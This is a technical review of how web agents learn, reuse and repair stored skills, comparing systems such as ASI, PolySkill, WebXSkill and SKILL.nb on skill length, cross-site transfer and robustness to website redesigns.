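A successful call to a skill of k actions replaces k decisions by the model with one. But the model doesn't check the page between those actions, so one failed action can make the whole call fail.

For example, if each action works 97% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the call, then a skill of four actions succeeds about 89% of the time (0.97⁴) and a skill of ten actions about 74%.

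Assume also that a failed call wastes one decision, after which the agent does the job by ordinary browsing. The average saving per call is then:

0.97ᵏ × (k − 1) − (1 − 0.97ᵏ) × 1 = k × 0.97ᵏ − 1

On average, the four-action skill saves 2.5 decisions per call and the ten-action skill saves 6.4, even though the longer skill fails more than twice as often. Unreliability alone therefore isn't a good reason to keep skills short, at least when failures waste few decisions. With these numbers, a failed call would have to waste about 27 decisions before the four-action skill saved more.

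The chance of reuse changes the result. Many tasks include a product search, but few include a search followed by the same sorting, the same choice of colour and the same wish list. The fourth column of this table contains made-up numbers for how often each skill fits:

| Actions in the skill | Calls that succeed | Decisions saved per call | Tasks it fits, out of 100 | Decisions saved over 100 tasks |
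|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 0.9 | 40 | 35 |
| 4 | 89% | 2.5 | 25 | 64 |
| 10 | 74% | 6.4 | 5 | 32 |

The mid-sized skill does best because it saves a useful amount of work and still fits a quarter of the tasks. This result depends heavily on the made-up column. If the ten-action skill fitted ten tasks instead of five, it would do equally well. Someone who files the same report every morning should probably store the whole routine.

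The calculation also assumes that every failure wastes only a little time. But a skill that fails halfway through an order may leave the wrong item in the cart or send the order to an old address. This is another reason to end a skill before any step that is hard to undo.

### Searching and saving are separate jobs

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, who built ASI, found that one of AWM's text workflows for the shopping site covers too much. The workflow, "Search for a product and add it to wish list", has four steps, from typing the product's name to pressing the wish-list link. They point out that it is poor guidance when a shopper wants to search for a product and put it in the cart. ASI's `search_product` stops after the search, so it suits both requests.

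A model reading the text workflow can follow the first three steps and skip the last, which saves the product to the wish list. A program covering the same four steps would save the product even if the shopper didn't want that. The size of a skill should therefore matter more when the skill is a program.

The experiments described earlier suggest that a skill's scope matters more when an agent runs it as a program than when a model reads it. AWM gave the model skills to read, and it did equally well on WebArena whether these were whole runs or extracted sub-tasks. When phone agents called recordings as programs, recordings of sub-tasks worked far more often than recordings of whole tasks.

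A good place to divide a routine is where the agent has to look at the page and make a choice. In the wish-list routine, this is the results page, where the agent must decide which product matches. The search before it and the button press after it need much less judgement.

Most of the systems use prompts that ask for fairly short skills. AWM sets only a minimum of two steps, while ASI asks for two to five and WebXSkill for three to six. SkillWeaver asks for short tasks that one call can finish, but excludes single clicks. The researchers didn't test these limits against other lengths, and Wang, Gandhi and colleagues say that how much a skill should cover needs more work. The closest thing to a test is SkillAny's comparison of short pieces with whole runs, in which the better size depended on when the agent chose its skills.

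WebXSkill's rules against duplicates make the scope of the first stored skill especially important. The prompt forbids adding a skill that differs from a stored one only in its final steps. Suppose the library already contains a skill that searches for a product, opens it and saves it to the wish list. If a new skill does the same but ends with "Add to Cart", the model would have to skip it or overwrite the first. Storing separate skills for searching, saving and adding to the cart would avoid this problem.

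Very small skills have drawbacks too. The agent has to find more of them and put them in the right order. Zhou and colleagues note in their survey that combining skills introduces new ways to fail, such as one skill producing output the next can't use.

Some jobs are too large for an agent to learn as a single skill. On a car site, SkillWeaver's explorer proposed a skill for requesting quotes on several cars. To learn it, the agent had to find every car and complete a separate request for each without failing once. Zheng and colleagues describe this as beyond their agent's abilities. A skill that requests one quote would be easier to practise, and the agent could call it once per car.

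### What the libraries contain

Wang, Wu and colleagues, who built WebXSkill, compared their library with those of SkillWeaver and WALT on WebArena. They counted the operations in each skill that act on the page, such as clicks and typing, and left out operations that only read it:

| Library | Skills per site | Page-changing operations per skill | Skills the agent ever called | Skill runs that succeeded |
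|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver | 87.6 | 1.6 | 8.2% | 84% |
| WALT | 8.2 | 4.5 | 22.0% | 67% |
| WebXSkill | over 100 | 3.8 | 12.9% | 77% |

SkillWeaver's low number of operations is surprising at first, because its prompt strongly favours long skills. The model has to rate each proposed skill's usefulness from 1 to 5, add the number of clicks and typing actions it would need, and pick the proposal with the highest total. A nearly useless skill with twelve actions would therefore beat a very useful one with six.

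The average is low because many of the functions only collect data. More than 60% of the functions in SkillWeaver's library retrieve information, such as every review on a page. The design encourages this, because after finishing a different kind of task, the explorer can propose a data-collection task on the page it has reached. The prompt also forbids the explorer to interact with user accounts on any site, which probably rules out many skills that change something. Read-only functions are also easier to test, because running them twice does no harm.

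A function that performs few actions can still save a lot of work. For example, one that lists every commit in a repository may need hardly any clicks, but it can spare the agent a lot of scrolling and reading.

WALT has far fewer skills because each one covers a whole feature of the site. Its search tool on the classifieds site does what another system might store as three functions. Prabhu and colleagues found that the site's shortest tools went straight to an address, while the longest mostly filled in forms. WALT's formula penalises extra operations, but it is used to compare ways of doing the same job, so a tool can still cover a large job.

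The agents used only a small part of each library. The percentages correspond to about seven different SkillWeaver functions per site, fewer than two WALT tools and about 15 WebXSkill skills. With only 154 tasks in the test, or about 31 per site, many skills had no chance to be useful. WebXSkill's agent also had better software for finding skills, so its lead is hard to attribute to the size of its skills.

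To reduce that problem, Wang, Wu and colleagues ran all three libraries in WebXSkill's software with GPT-5. The agent completed 92 tasks with no skills, 92 with SkillWeaver's functions, 96 with WALT's tools and 107 with WebXSkill's own skills. This is better evidence that a library's contents matter. It still doesn't isolate the effect of skill length, because the libraries also differ in coverage and in how their builders tested them.

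Adding skills to WebXSkill's library helped, but with diminishing returns. A library built from a quarter of the practice runs had 105 skills, and the agent completed 62.8% of the tasks with it. With 474 skills it completed 68.8%, and with all 591 it completed 69.5%. The last 117 skills raised the share of tasks in which the agent used a skill from 52% to 71%, but added only about one completed task. Most of the extra uses were evidently on tasks the agent could already do.

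The success rates of the skill runs fit the earlier calculation quite well. Across the three libraries, the success rate fell as the number of operations per skill rose. If every operation in a library were equally reliable, the three rates would imply 90% to 93% reliability per operation, below the 97% assumed above. At 92%, a four-action skill would succeed 72% of the time and a ten-action skill 43%.

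However, these are only three libraries, and Prabhu and colleagues report almost no failures for WALT's tools on the classifieds site, which wasn't part of this test. An agent can also complete a task after a skill step fails. On the store's administration pages, only 52% of WebXSkill's skill runs succeeded. The most common fault was an unnecessary final click, meant to close a menu, on an element that couldn't be clicked. The useful steps had already worked, and the agent still completed 80% of the affected tasks.

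### Is repairing a single skill a new idea?

Lu and colleagues write that ContractSkill repairs one skill at a time, while most earlier research studies "workflow collections, APIs, or broader memory structures". Their description of earlier research fits AWM, which doesn't run a stored workflow to test it.

Lu and colleagues also have ASI and SkillWeaver in mind, but their criticism is less fair to these two. ASI runs new functions before keeping them, although it may test several together. SkillWeaver calls its result an API library, but it tests and debugs each function separately. If the agent later uses a function and fails, the prompt suggests improving that function's documentation, and a new version with the same name replaces the old one.

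WALT is even closer to ContractSkill, but Lu and colleagues leave it out of their discussion of earlier skills. When a WALT tool fails a test, the system reports the kind of fault, and the agent that builds the tools changes the selector, the list of accepted values or the script. This is much like ContractSkill's error codes and local edits. Prabhu and colleagues describe WALT's tools as carrying "explicit contracts, examples, and validation traces".

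The papers differ partly in emphasis, since Prabhu, Zheng and their colleagues mainly measure how a whole library affects an agent's performance, while Lu and colleagues measure how repair affects individual skills. ContractSkill's method is also stricter because it allows only a few kinds of edit, whereas SkillWeaver's model can rewrite an entire function to fix one line.

ContractSkill gives up the advantages of a library in return, and leaves larger collections of skills to later work. Contracts for saving two different products would each contain a copy of the search steps, so the system might have to repair the same fault twice. Two routines that called a shared `search_product` function would need only one repair.

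## Can a skill learned on one website work on another?

A skill for sorting products on one shopping site can fail on another, even if both offer sorting. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, who built ASI, found this when they tried functions from WebArena's shop on Target's real website. The WebArena shop has a drop-down menu for sorting, so ASI's function picks an option from it. On Target, the sorting options are in a sidebar that the agent has to open first. Sorting there takes different actions, so a better selector wouldn't fix the function.

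ASI's search function did work on Target because the agent locates the search box itself and most shops let people type a product name and press Enter.

### Ten queries on each real site

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested skills from WebArena's shop on Target, from its forum on Reddit, and from its map site on Google Maps. They used ten queries per pair of sites and gave partial credit for some unfinished tasks. This table gives the success rate and average number of steps:

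| Real site | No skills | AWM (text) | ASI (programs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0%, 5.4 steps | 80.0%, 5.0 steps | 90.0%, 3.4 steps |
| Reddit | 40.0%, 4.8 steps | 56.7%, 4.8 steps | 76.7%, 4.4 steps |
| Google Maps | 63.3%, 7.4 steps | 100.0%, 6.2 steps | 93.3%, 4.4 steps |

Both kinds of skill helped on Reddit and Google Maps, so some of what the agents learned transferred. AWM did better than ASI on Google Maps, perhaps because a model can adapt text instructions to an unfamiliar page. On Target, ASI led by one query out of ten.

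Across the three sites, ASI had a higher success rate than AWM, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). There is better evidence that ASI takes fewer steps (p = 0.04). The agent rarely tried to use functions that no longer fitted, so they did little harm.

Letting the agents learn on the new sites made little difference. AWM's success rate on Reddit rose to 63.3%, but it took more steps on all three sites. ASI's success rate didn't change, and it saved at most 0.4 steps.

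The researchers used only queries that look up information, to avoid risky actions on real sites. The results therefore can't show whether a function that saves something to a wish list would work on another site.

### One goal, separate code for each shop

*PolySkill* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with the sorting problem by separating what a skill does from how it works on each site. An abstract skill states the goal and the inputs, and each website has its own implementation. This is similar to polymorphism in programming, where several classes share function names but contain different code.

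A made-up version for two shops might look like this:

```
class Shop:                        # shared by every shop
    search_product(query)          # goal and input only
    sort_results(order)            # goal and input only

    show_cheapest(query):          # uses the two skills above
        search_product(query)
        sort_results("lowest price")

class ShopA(Shop):
    search_product(query):
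        type the query in the search box
        press Enter
    sort_results(order):
        choose the order from the drop-down menu

class ShopB(Shop):
    search_product(query):
        press the magnifying glass
        type the query in the box that opens
        press "Go"
    sort_results(order):
        open the sidebar
        choose the order there
```

The agent can call `search_product` on either shop without specifying which version to run. `show_cheapest` needs no separate version, because it only calls the other two skills.

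PolySkill learns functions from successful runs and tests them as ASI does. On the first shopping site, the agent also has to create the shared class. When it learns a function, it adds the name and inputs to that class, then writes the code for the current site. On a second shopping site, it starts with a list of functions to implement. It still has to complete a search there before it can write that site's search function, so the code doesn't transfer.

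This arrangement also helps the agent retain what it has already learned. Yu, Li and colleagues trained agents on WebArena's shop, then on Amazon, then on Target. ASI's performance on the first shop fell after it learned the other two, while PolySkill's stayed about the same and ended 4.9 percentage points above ASI's.

### PolySkill's gains depend on practice

The abstract of *PolySkill* (ICLR 2026) reports gains of up to 9.4% on Mind2Web and 13.9% on unseen websites. Both figures are in percentage points, and neither seems to measure transfer to new websites.

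The Mind2Web gain comes from new tasks on familiar sites, as these results with GPT-4.1 show:

| Mind2Web test | No skills | ASI, fixed library | PolySkill, fixed library | ASI, still learning | PolySkill, still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, familiar sites | 53.8% | 52.3% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| New sites | 56.2% | 54.9% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 61.3% |
| New subject areas | 62.3% | 57.3% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 63.4% |

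On new sites, PolySkill's fixed library raised success by only 1.4 points. With three other models, the change ranged from −0.9 to +0.5 points. The agent gained more when it kept learning during the test, but it was then practising on the new sites. When both methods keep learning, PolySkill leads ASI by 2.6 points on new sites, which is probably the fairest measure of what the shared classes add.

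In new subject areas, PolySkill's fixed library scored 60.1%, no better than having no skills. The table lists 62.3% for the agent without skills, but this may be a misprint, because the differences printed beside the other results imply 60.2%.

The 13.9-point gain matches the rise in the WebArena average with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 45.6% to 59.5%. On WebArena, the agent learns from the same sites it is tested on. The paper reports averages of 59.5% for PolySkill and 55.8% for ASI, but weighting its results for individual sites by the number of tasks gives 57.2% and 56.6%, so PolySkill's real lead over ASI may be less than a point.

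A separate experiment on three shops gives the clearest picture of transfer. The agent had no set tasks during practice and chose what to try:

| Where PolySkill practised | WebArena's shop | Amazon | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.4% | 47.3% | 60.5% |
| WebArena's shop | 42.3% | 50.2% | 61.2% |
| Amazon | 38.1% | 69.5% | 61.5% |
| Target | 38.0% | 48.5% | 77.0% |
| All three | 43.1% | 66.7% | 75.2% |

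Practice on one shop raised success on the others by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, and the agent used fewer than 4% of its skills on those other shops. Practice on Amazon raised success on Amazon by 22 points. PolySkill's abstract skills are of little use on a shop until someone has written the code for it.

They may still make practice more productive. When both methods practised on the three shops in the same order, PolySkill scored 2.3 to 6.1 points higher than SkillWeaver on each.

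Yu, Li and colleagues report inconsistent figures for reuse, which they define as the share of learned skills that the agent uses at least once in the test. In their introduction, they report 31% on unseen sites, compared with less than 18% for earlier methods, but in their conclusion they report 73%, compared with less than 31%. The introduction's figure of 31% fits their other results better, such as the 20.4% reuse reached on WebArena's shop.

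According to the abstract, the number of steps also fell by over 20%. On WebArena's shop, the average fell from about 6.1 steps to between 3.3 and 4.4 with PolySkill, ASI and SkillWeaver. ASI had the largest reduction, although it reused fewer of its skills than PolySkill.

### Matching forms instead of shops

PolySkill shares skills only between sites of the same kind, so a skill learned on a forum can't be reused on a shopping site. But posting on a forum and writing a product review both involve filling in a short title and some text, then pressing a button. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillMigrator, which matches skills by patterns like this.

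Each stored skill has a one-sentence purpose, a type of operation (such as filling in fields and submitting them), and a list of slots. The slot for a title, for example, lists synonyms such as "subject", "headline" and "summary". The skill includes an outline of the page where the agent learned it but no element numbers.

For a new task, a planner first splits the request into smaller jobs and lists the values each one needs. The system then compares every stored skill with the job and the current page:

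score = 0.6 × text similarity + 0.4 × layout similarity

The text part compares descriptions using embeddings. The layout part counts the edits needed to turn one page's tree of elements into the other's, divides that number by the size of the larger tree, and subtracts the result from 1. If the larger tree has 25 elements and turning one into the other takes ten edits, the layout similarity is 0.6. With a text similarity of 0.5, the total is 0.54.

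If the best score is below 0.20, the agent uses ordinary actions. Otherwise, the system matches the values to the skill's slots and the slots to fields on the page. In the paper's example, a forum skill's title goes into a field called "Summary" and its body into one called "Review". Software then fills in the fields and presses the button without calling the model for each action.

On WebArena, SkillMigrator used fewer model calls than PolySkill but also completed fewer tasks:

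| Agent, with GPT-4.1 | Success | Model calls per successful task |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 38.5% | 6.5 |
| ASI | 46.5% | 6.2 |
| PolySkill | 49.3% | 5.9 |
| SkillMigrator | 45.7% | 5.4 |

He, Cui and colleagues describe this as a saving at a matched success rate, but the rates differ by 3.6 points, or about 29 tasks. The success rates for the other agents are identical to those in Yu, Li and colleagues' paper, so they were probably taken from that paper rather than from new runs.

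The count of model calls is also incomplete. It includes one call for each ordinary action and none for using a skill, although an agent like PolySkill's has to call the model to choose a skill. It also leaves out SkillMigrator's planner. Because the count covers only successful runs, an agent that fails the harder tasks can appear more efficient.

Mind2Web's new subject areas are a better test of transfer. With a fixed library, SkillMigrator reused 28.1% of its skills there, compared with 22.7% for PolySkill. It needed 6.6 model calls per successful task, while the agent without skills needed 8.0. But it completed 59.4% of the tasks, which is no better than the agent without skills. So matching by pattern seems to save model calls in unfamiliar subject areas without helping the agent complete more tasks.

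Layout matters much more than wording for finding these patterns. With text similarity alone, success on WebArena fell from 45.7% to 39.2%, almost the same as with no skills. With layout alone, success stayed within 0.6 points of the full system's rate. Removing the synonyms made little difference on WebArena but lowered the score by 2.4 points in Mind2Web's new subject areas, where sites use different labels.

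He, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that pages with the same structure can behave differently. For example, a form that sends a question to a seller and one that places an order may both have a few fields and a button. Mistaking one for the other would be much worse than failing to find a skill.

### Skills from the wrong websites

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether WebXSkill's text instructions could transfer without any special matching of page structure. They gave GPT-5 skills from WebArena's sites and tested it on the same 11 WebVoyager sites as before:

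| Skills available to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 71.9% |
| None, but up to three actions at once | 74.4% |
| From the target sites, read as text | 82.7% |
| From WebArena only, read as text | 85.1% |
| From the target sites, run by software | 86.1% |

Agents did at least as well with skills from other websites (85.1%) as with skills made for the site they were using (82.7%). The percentages for each site are consistent with a total of 469 tasks, so the gap is about 11 tasks. On live websites, that is too small to show that skills from other sites are better, but agents clearly did better with them than with no skills.

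With skills, the agent completed 15 more of the 44 tasks on ESPN, a gain that is hard to explain by knowledge of a similar site because WebArena has no sports site. If the agent were mainly using such knowledge, Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps should have gained most, since WebArena has a shop, a code-hosting site and a map site. Together, these three gained 12 tasks out of 123, although Amazon and GitHub had little room to improve because the agent already completed 90% and 85% of their tasks without skills.

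General advice on procedure is a more likely explanation. An instruction to use the site's search box, replace the old text and then apply a filter could help on a sports site even if it was learned on a shopping site. The agent would find everything specific to ESPN by reading the page.

The foreign library had two other advantages, though. It came from 2,500 practice tasks, compared with 600 for the WebVoyager sites. The system also searched the foreign library by meaning, whereas it normally finds a site's own skills by the page's address. The comparison therefore changes the amount of practice and the search method as well as the source of the skills.

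The experiments also didn't test instructions that describe no real skill, such as a prompt telling the agent to search, filter and check its answer. Such a prompt might have produced much of the gain, so it's hard to know how much the stored WebArena routines contributed.

The results on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were less impressive. Averaged over three judge models, agents completed 57.9% of the tasks without skills, 62.1% when they could take up to three actions at once, and 67.1% with WebArena skills. But one judge rated the agent with WebArena skills slightly below the agent that could take up to three actions at once.

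Skills from other websites don't always help. *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026) presents 50 text skills for finding economic data on official websites. When an agent using GPT-5-mini was given the right skill for a new task on the same site, its success rate rose from 41.0% to 49.3%. When the agent had to choose from all 50, the skills helped most on tasks with a direct match, but approximate matches on other tasks cancelled out the gain. Statistics sites often list similar figures with different units or dates, so an agent following a slightly wrong procedure can return the wrong number.

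### Which parts transfer, and what does it cost?

A skill's goal transfers most easily. Many shopping sites let people search, sort and save products, so an agent can look for those functions on a new site. The order of steps also transfers when sites follow the same convention, as with a search box or a simple form, but the order did not work for sorting on Target.

Selectors generally don't transfer, because two shops rarely build their buttons the same way. A skill can instead describe an element in words, such as "the search input", and have a model find it on each page. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *SCAFFOLD*, training agents on one site and testing them on another for 30 pairs of sites from Online-Mind2Web. SCAFFOLD averaged 35.9%, compared with 16.6% for SkillWeaver, whose functions contain selectors. Skills from GitHub transferred least well, with SCAFFOLD scoring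 27% to 31%, because GitHub's pages for issues and code changes have little in common with a shop.

The descriptions probably explain only part of that lead. SCAFFOLD also trains its model on successful runs, which SkillWeaver doesn't do. Without this training, SCAFFOLD's success rate on a separate set of unfamiliar sites fell from 43.5% to 34.0%.

Looking for elements on each page takes extra model calls. For each successful WebArena task, SCAFFOLD made 5.3 calls to its main model, 7.1 to a small model that finds elements, and 4.6 to a judge. SkillWeaver made 9.6 calls to its main model. SCAFFOLD still used fewer tokens than SkillWeaver (79,000 compared with 118,000) because the extra calls were short.

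Leaving all the steps to the main model is more flexible than running a program, but loses most of the program's efficiency. GPT-5 took no fewer steps on WebArena when it read WebXSkill's skills. Wang, Wu and colleagues don't report the number of steps taken with the foreign skills on WebVoyager, but there is little reason to expect fewer.

Writing new code for each site restores the efficiency, but the practice this requires uses tokens. On Mind2Web, PolySkill spent about 13,400 tokens per task on writing and checking skills, and saved about 5,700 in operating the site. If one task were enough to learn a site's functions, the savings would exceed the tokens spent on learning them after about three more tasks there. For a shop that a user visits once, a text skill from another shop is probably the better choice.

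## What happens to stored skills when the website changes?

A redesign can break a skill as easily as a move to a different shop can. The wish-list button may get a new name, or the sorting menu may move into a sidebar. But the agent already has a library for the redesigned shop, and it gets no notice that the library is out of date.

Most benchmarks can't measure how site changes affect stored skills, because the agent learns and works on the same version of each site. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) lets agents learn skills on one version of a site, then changes the site and tests the agents on the new version.

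### Three ways to change a site

SkillShift-Bench has 355 tasks on GitLab (code hosting), Magento (running an online shop) and WordPress (publishing). The goal, the products or projects involved, the available functions and the scoring all stay the same. Only the website changes, in three ways:

- **New version or theme.** GitLab moves from version 12.0 to 16.0 and Magento from 1.9 to 2.4, with equivalent data. WordPress keeps its version and data but gets a different theme.
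- **Altered pages.** After each page loads, software changes its fonts, spacing and button styles. It also removes or changes attributes that selectors rely on and swaps some simple HTML tags for similar ones. Buttons keep their text and still work.
- **Pop-ups.** A full-screen window covers the page, and the agent can't click anything underneath until it closes the window. In the main tests, this happens once per task.

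The agents attempt the tasks on the original and new versions, each shown in three forms: plain, with altered pages, and with a pop-up. The researchers checked by hand that every task could be solved in all six conditions.

These are the success rates, averaged over DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Condition | AWM | ASI | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 50.1% | 53.7% | 35.1% | 46.8% |
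| Original site, altered pages | 43.4% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Original site, pop-up | 22.5% | 24.4% | 15.6% | 25.5% |
| New version | 41.3% | 41.8% | 17.8% | 41.2% |
| New version, altered pages | 37.7% | 33.2% | 13.9% | 32.7% |
| New version, pop-up | 16.9% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% |

ASI lost 12 points on the new version and another 26 when a pop-up appeared there. AWM lost 9 points and then another 24, even though its workflows are only text and the model chooses every click itself. Storing skills as text therefore gives little protection. SkillWeaver's success rate halved on the new version, while WALT's fell by less than six points.

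The average success rate across the four methods and both versions was 41.0% on plain sites, 35.2% with altered pages and 18.7% with pop-ups. The share of skill calls that failed rose from 9.8% on plain sites to 16.7% with altered pages and 27.6% with pop-ups. AWM has no skill calls, and ASI and WALT called skills so rarely that their failure rates are rough estimates.

### How the agents failed

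Chen and colleagues looked at Magento tasks that ASI, using GPT-5 mini, solved on the original site but failed after a version change. On the new version, the agent often gave up early or answered wrongly. One task asked for the total payment of the last five completed orders. On the original site, the agent opened the order list and found the answer in five steps. On the new version, it took a single action and returned an out-of-date figure.

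The agent tended to get stuck on altered pages. In one task, it tried to choose an order status from what had been a menu, but the element was now a table heading. It repeated the failed action until it ran out of steps. The cause may be the familiar problem of changing element numbers, since the benchmark's alterations shouldn't turn a menu into a heading.

Pop-ups caused the most failures. Of the 29 tasks that ASI solved on the original site but failed with a pop-up, 26 ended because the agent ran out of steps. In one task, which involved finding reviews containing the word "decent", the agent noticed a problem and asked whether it could continue, but never closed the pop-up.

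### Are outdated skills to blame?

These results don't isolate the effect of outdated skills, because all four methods being compared use skills. A window that blocks every click would also stop an agent without skills.

The new version may also be easier or harder to use for reasons unrelated to skills. In a separate test on Magento, AWM completed 49.1% of tasks on the new version but only 32.5% on the original, where it had learned its workflows.

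Chen and colleagues also had ASI learn a fresh library on Magento's new version. On altered pages, the agent completed 35.1% of tasks using the fresh library and 36.8% using the old one. With pop-ups, it completed 14.9% and 16.7%, respectively. The percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, so the agent completed two fewer tasks with the fresh library in both cases. If outdated skills were the main cause of failure in these conditions, the fresh library should have helped. It would have had a better chance of helping on the new version without altered pages or pop-ups, but the comparison doesn't include that condition.

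### Choosing actions that the page allows

The remedy in *SkillShift-Bench* leaves the library alone and changes how the agent chooses its next action. The method, called MPCR, works in four stages:

1. The agent proposes two actions, which can be skills or ordinary clicks and typing.
2. Software checks whether each action's target is on the page, visible, enabled and free of anything covering it.
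3. A fixed formula scores both actions. It rewards relevance, likely progress and readiness, among other things, and penalises risk.
4. A model compares the two actions, using the checks and scores, and picks one.

Suppose a pop-up covers the shop's home page. The agent might propose both calling `search_product` and pressing "Close". The software reports that something covers the search box, so the model should choose "Close". Both actions always reach the final comparison, however low their scores.

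With GPT-5 mini and the same ASI library, reranking changed the success rates as follows:

| Condition | ASI | ASI with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Original site | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Original site, altered pages | 53.0% | 57.1% |
| Original site, pop-up | 26.7% | 33.2% |
| New version | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| New version, altered pages | 34.3% | 37.2% |
| New version, pop-up | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Average | 37.9% | 41.3% |

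Reranking helped most with pop-ups on the original site, where it added 6.6 points. It added only half a point on the redesigned version. It also added 3.9 points on the unchanged original site, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making better decisions in general.

An experiment on Magento supports this explanation. Taking the agent's first proposal gave 32.7% success, averaged over the six conditions. Letting a model choose between proposals without the page checks raised this to 37.0%, and adding the checks raised it to 39.2%. About two thirds of the gain came from comparing alternatives and one third from checking the page. When software used the scores alone to choose, success fell to 27.9%.

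The method also works with text skills. On Magento, it raised AWM's average from 28.1% to 36.1%, with gains in all six conditions. But when a pop-up returned after every page change, ASI with reranking completed only 20.4% of tasks on the original site and 8.8% on the new version.

### What the theorem promises

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised version of this approach. The agent starts with a preference for certain actions, which represents its skill library. It adjusts that preference using only results from recent tasks, because the site may have changed since the older ones.

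The theorem limits the agent's regret, which is the gap between its expected score and the score of the best strategy for the site at that moment. Both scores include a penalty for departing from the initial preferences. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, total regret over K tasks is very likely to be at most

K^(2/3) × (V + 1)^(1/3)

where V is the total amount of change in the site between one task and the next, added up over all the tasks. If V stays the same, eight times as many tasks give a limit only four times as high, so the limit per task halves. If the site keeps changing by the same amount after every task, V grows as fast as K, and the theorem no longer promises any improvement.

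The proof assumes a finite number of page states, a fixed list of actions for each state, and initial preferences that give every action some chance of being chosen. It also assumes that the site changes only between tasks, and that V is known in advance, because V is needed to choose how many recent tasks the agent should consider.

MPCR responds to the current page and the current task's history, but it doesn't learn in this way because it keeps no statistics from earlier tasks. The theorem supports the general idea of combining old preferences with recent evidence, but it doesn't guarantee anything about MPCR's success rate.

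### Steps that can switch from code to text

El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026), in *SKILL.nb*, make the stored skill itself more flexible. Each step has a goal and written instructions, and it can also have code. Checks run before and after the step. A made-up step for the wish list might look like this:

```
goal:          Save the open product to the wish list.
check before:  The page's heading contains {product_name}.
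code:          click(link "Add to Wish List")
instructions:  Find the control that saves this product
               for later, and use it.
check after:   The wish list contains {product_name}.
```

The system tries the code first. If the final check fails, the model follows the written instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the goal alone. For example, if a redesign renames the link to "Save for later", the code for that step fails and the model finds the renamed link, while the other steps can still run as code.

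The checks have to be reliable. If a step works but its final check wrongly fails, the agent may repeat the step. That does little harm if the step adds an item to a wish list, but at checkout it could place the order twice.

SKILL.nb uses evidence from past runs to decide how to store each step. A step gets code once enough successful runs support it, and the code has to pass validation. If the step then needs too many repairs, the system goes back to written instructions. It retires a whole workflow when repairs become too expensive across its steps, using this measure:

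repair burden = average over all steps of min(1, cost of the step's repairs ÷ cost of the most expensive repair on record)

Suppose the largest single repair on record used 10,000 tokens. In a four-step workflow, repairs to one step have used a total of 15,000 tokens, repairs to another have used 5,000, and the other two steps have needed none. Each step's total is divided by 10,000 and capped at 1, which gives 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The burden is the average, 0.375. The cap keeps one step's repairs from ruling out the whole workflow. The system sets its thresholds by replaying past decisions and choosing the values that use the fewest tokens while keeping the estimated rate of bad updates within a limit.

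### Moving GitLab to a newer version

To test SKILL.nb on a redesign, El Hattami and colleagues let agents learn on GitLab 15.7 and then used the same libraries on GitLab 18.9, without further learning. They compared the results with agents that started fresh on 18.9. The test covered 180 tasks and included ReasoningBank, which stores written strategies from earlier runs:

| Method | Fresh start on 18.9 | Library from 15.7 |
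|---|---|---|
| AWM | 48.9% | 34.4% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |

SKILL.nb did just as well with the old library, while AWM lost 14 points and ReasoningBank 11. On GitLab 16.11, SKILL.nb completed three fewer tasks because of its old library. The other methods' memories often kept outdated details such as element identifiers.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm from old memories, because only the agent that starts fresh can learn from each task on the new version. Part of AWM's 14-point loss may therefore come from that agent's learning during the test, rather than from the old workflows. Adding an agent with no memory would show whether using the old workflows was worse than using none.

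SKILL.nb's result is still impressive because its library was frozen too. A separate test on 258 difficult WebArena tasks suggests that mixing code and text helps. The full system completed 38.4%, compared with 33.3% using only text, 31.0% using only code and 32.6% without checks. El Hattami and colleagues didn't repeat these comparisons on the newer GitLab versions, so it isn't certain that the switch from code to text explains the result there.

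SKILL.nb fixed 72.9% of the stored procedures that had stopped working, and its updates broke 4.2% of procedures. AWM fixed 58.0% and broke 17.0%.

### Checking assumptions before a skill fails

SKILL.nb detects a change only when an agent uses the skill. A monitor could check for changes beforehand, but *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, finds that current systems rarely do this. Skills that call web APIs need such checks as much as skills that click buttons do. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) warns that stored API calls can fail silently when the server's addresses or parameters change.

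Fan and colleagues use the term "skill drift" for skills that stop working because something outside them has changed. They treat drift as a broken contract. A skill relies on certain facts, such as an address or a software version, and it drifts when one of them stops being true.

The SkillGuard monitor first separates the facts a skill needs from those it only mentions. For example, a software version matters if the skill installs that version, but probably not if it only appears in a comment. Simple checks of every address and version raised false alarms in 40% of cases without real drift, while SkillGuard, by making this distinction, raised none in 599 cases.

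However, SkillGuard misses many real changes. In a check of 49 real skills, it flagged 12 of the 22 that had drifted and missed the other 10. It also flagged two more skills, which later turned out to have drifted as well. In tests with known changes, its best model detected every changed address and version but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings, data formats and outdated functions. It failed to repair any of the three skills affected by a change in how users sign in.

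These were software-engineering skills, so the results may not carry over to websites. A monitor could easily check whether a shop's search address still works, but checking whether the wish-list button has moved would be harder because the monitor might have to sign in and open a product first.

### What web testers already know

For years, software developers have tested websites with recorded scripts that click through the pages, and these scripts also break when the site changes. *Erratum* (2021) cites an estimate that 74% of these breakages happen because a selector can't find its element.

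Repair tools look for the element on the new page that best matches the old one. WATER, an early tool, compares properties of individual elements. Erratum compares the structure of the old and new pages, which made its repairs 67% more accurate than WATER's, according to *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022). That paper's method, Similo, is meant to prevent breakages by comparing several properties of an element instead of relying on one selector.

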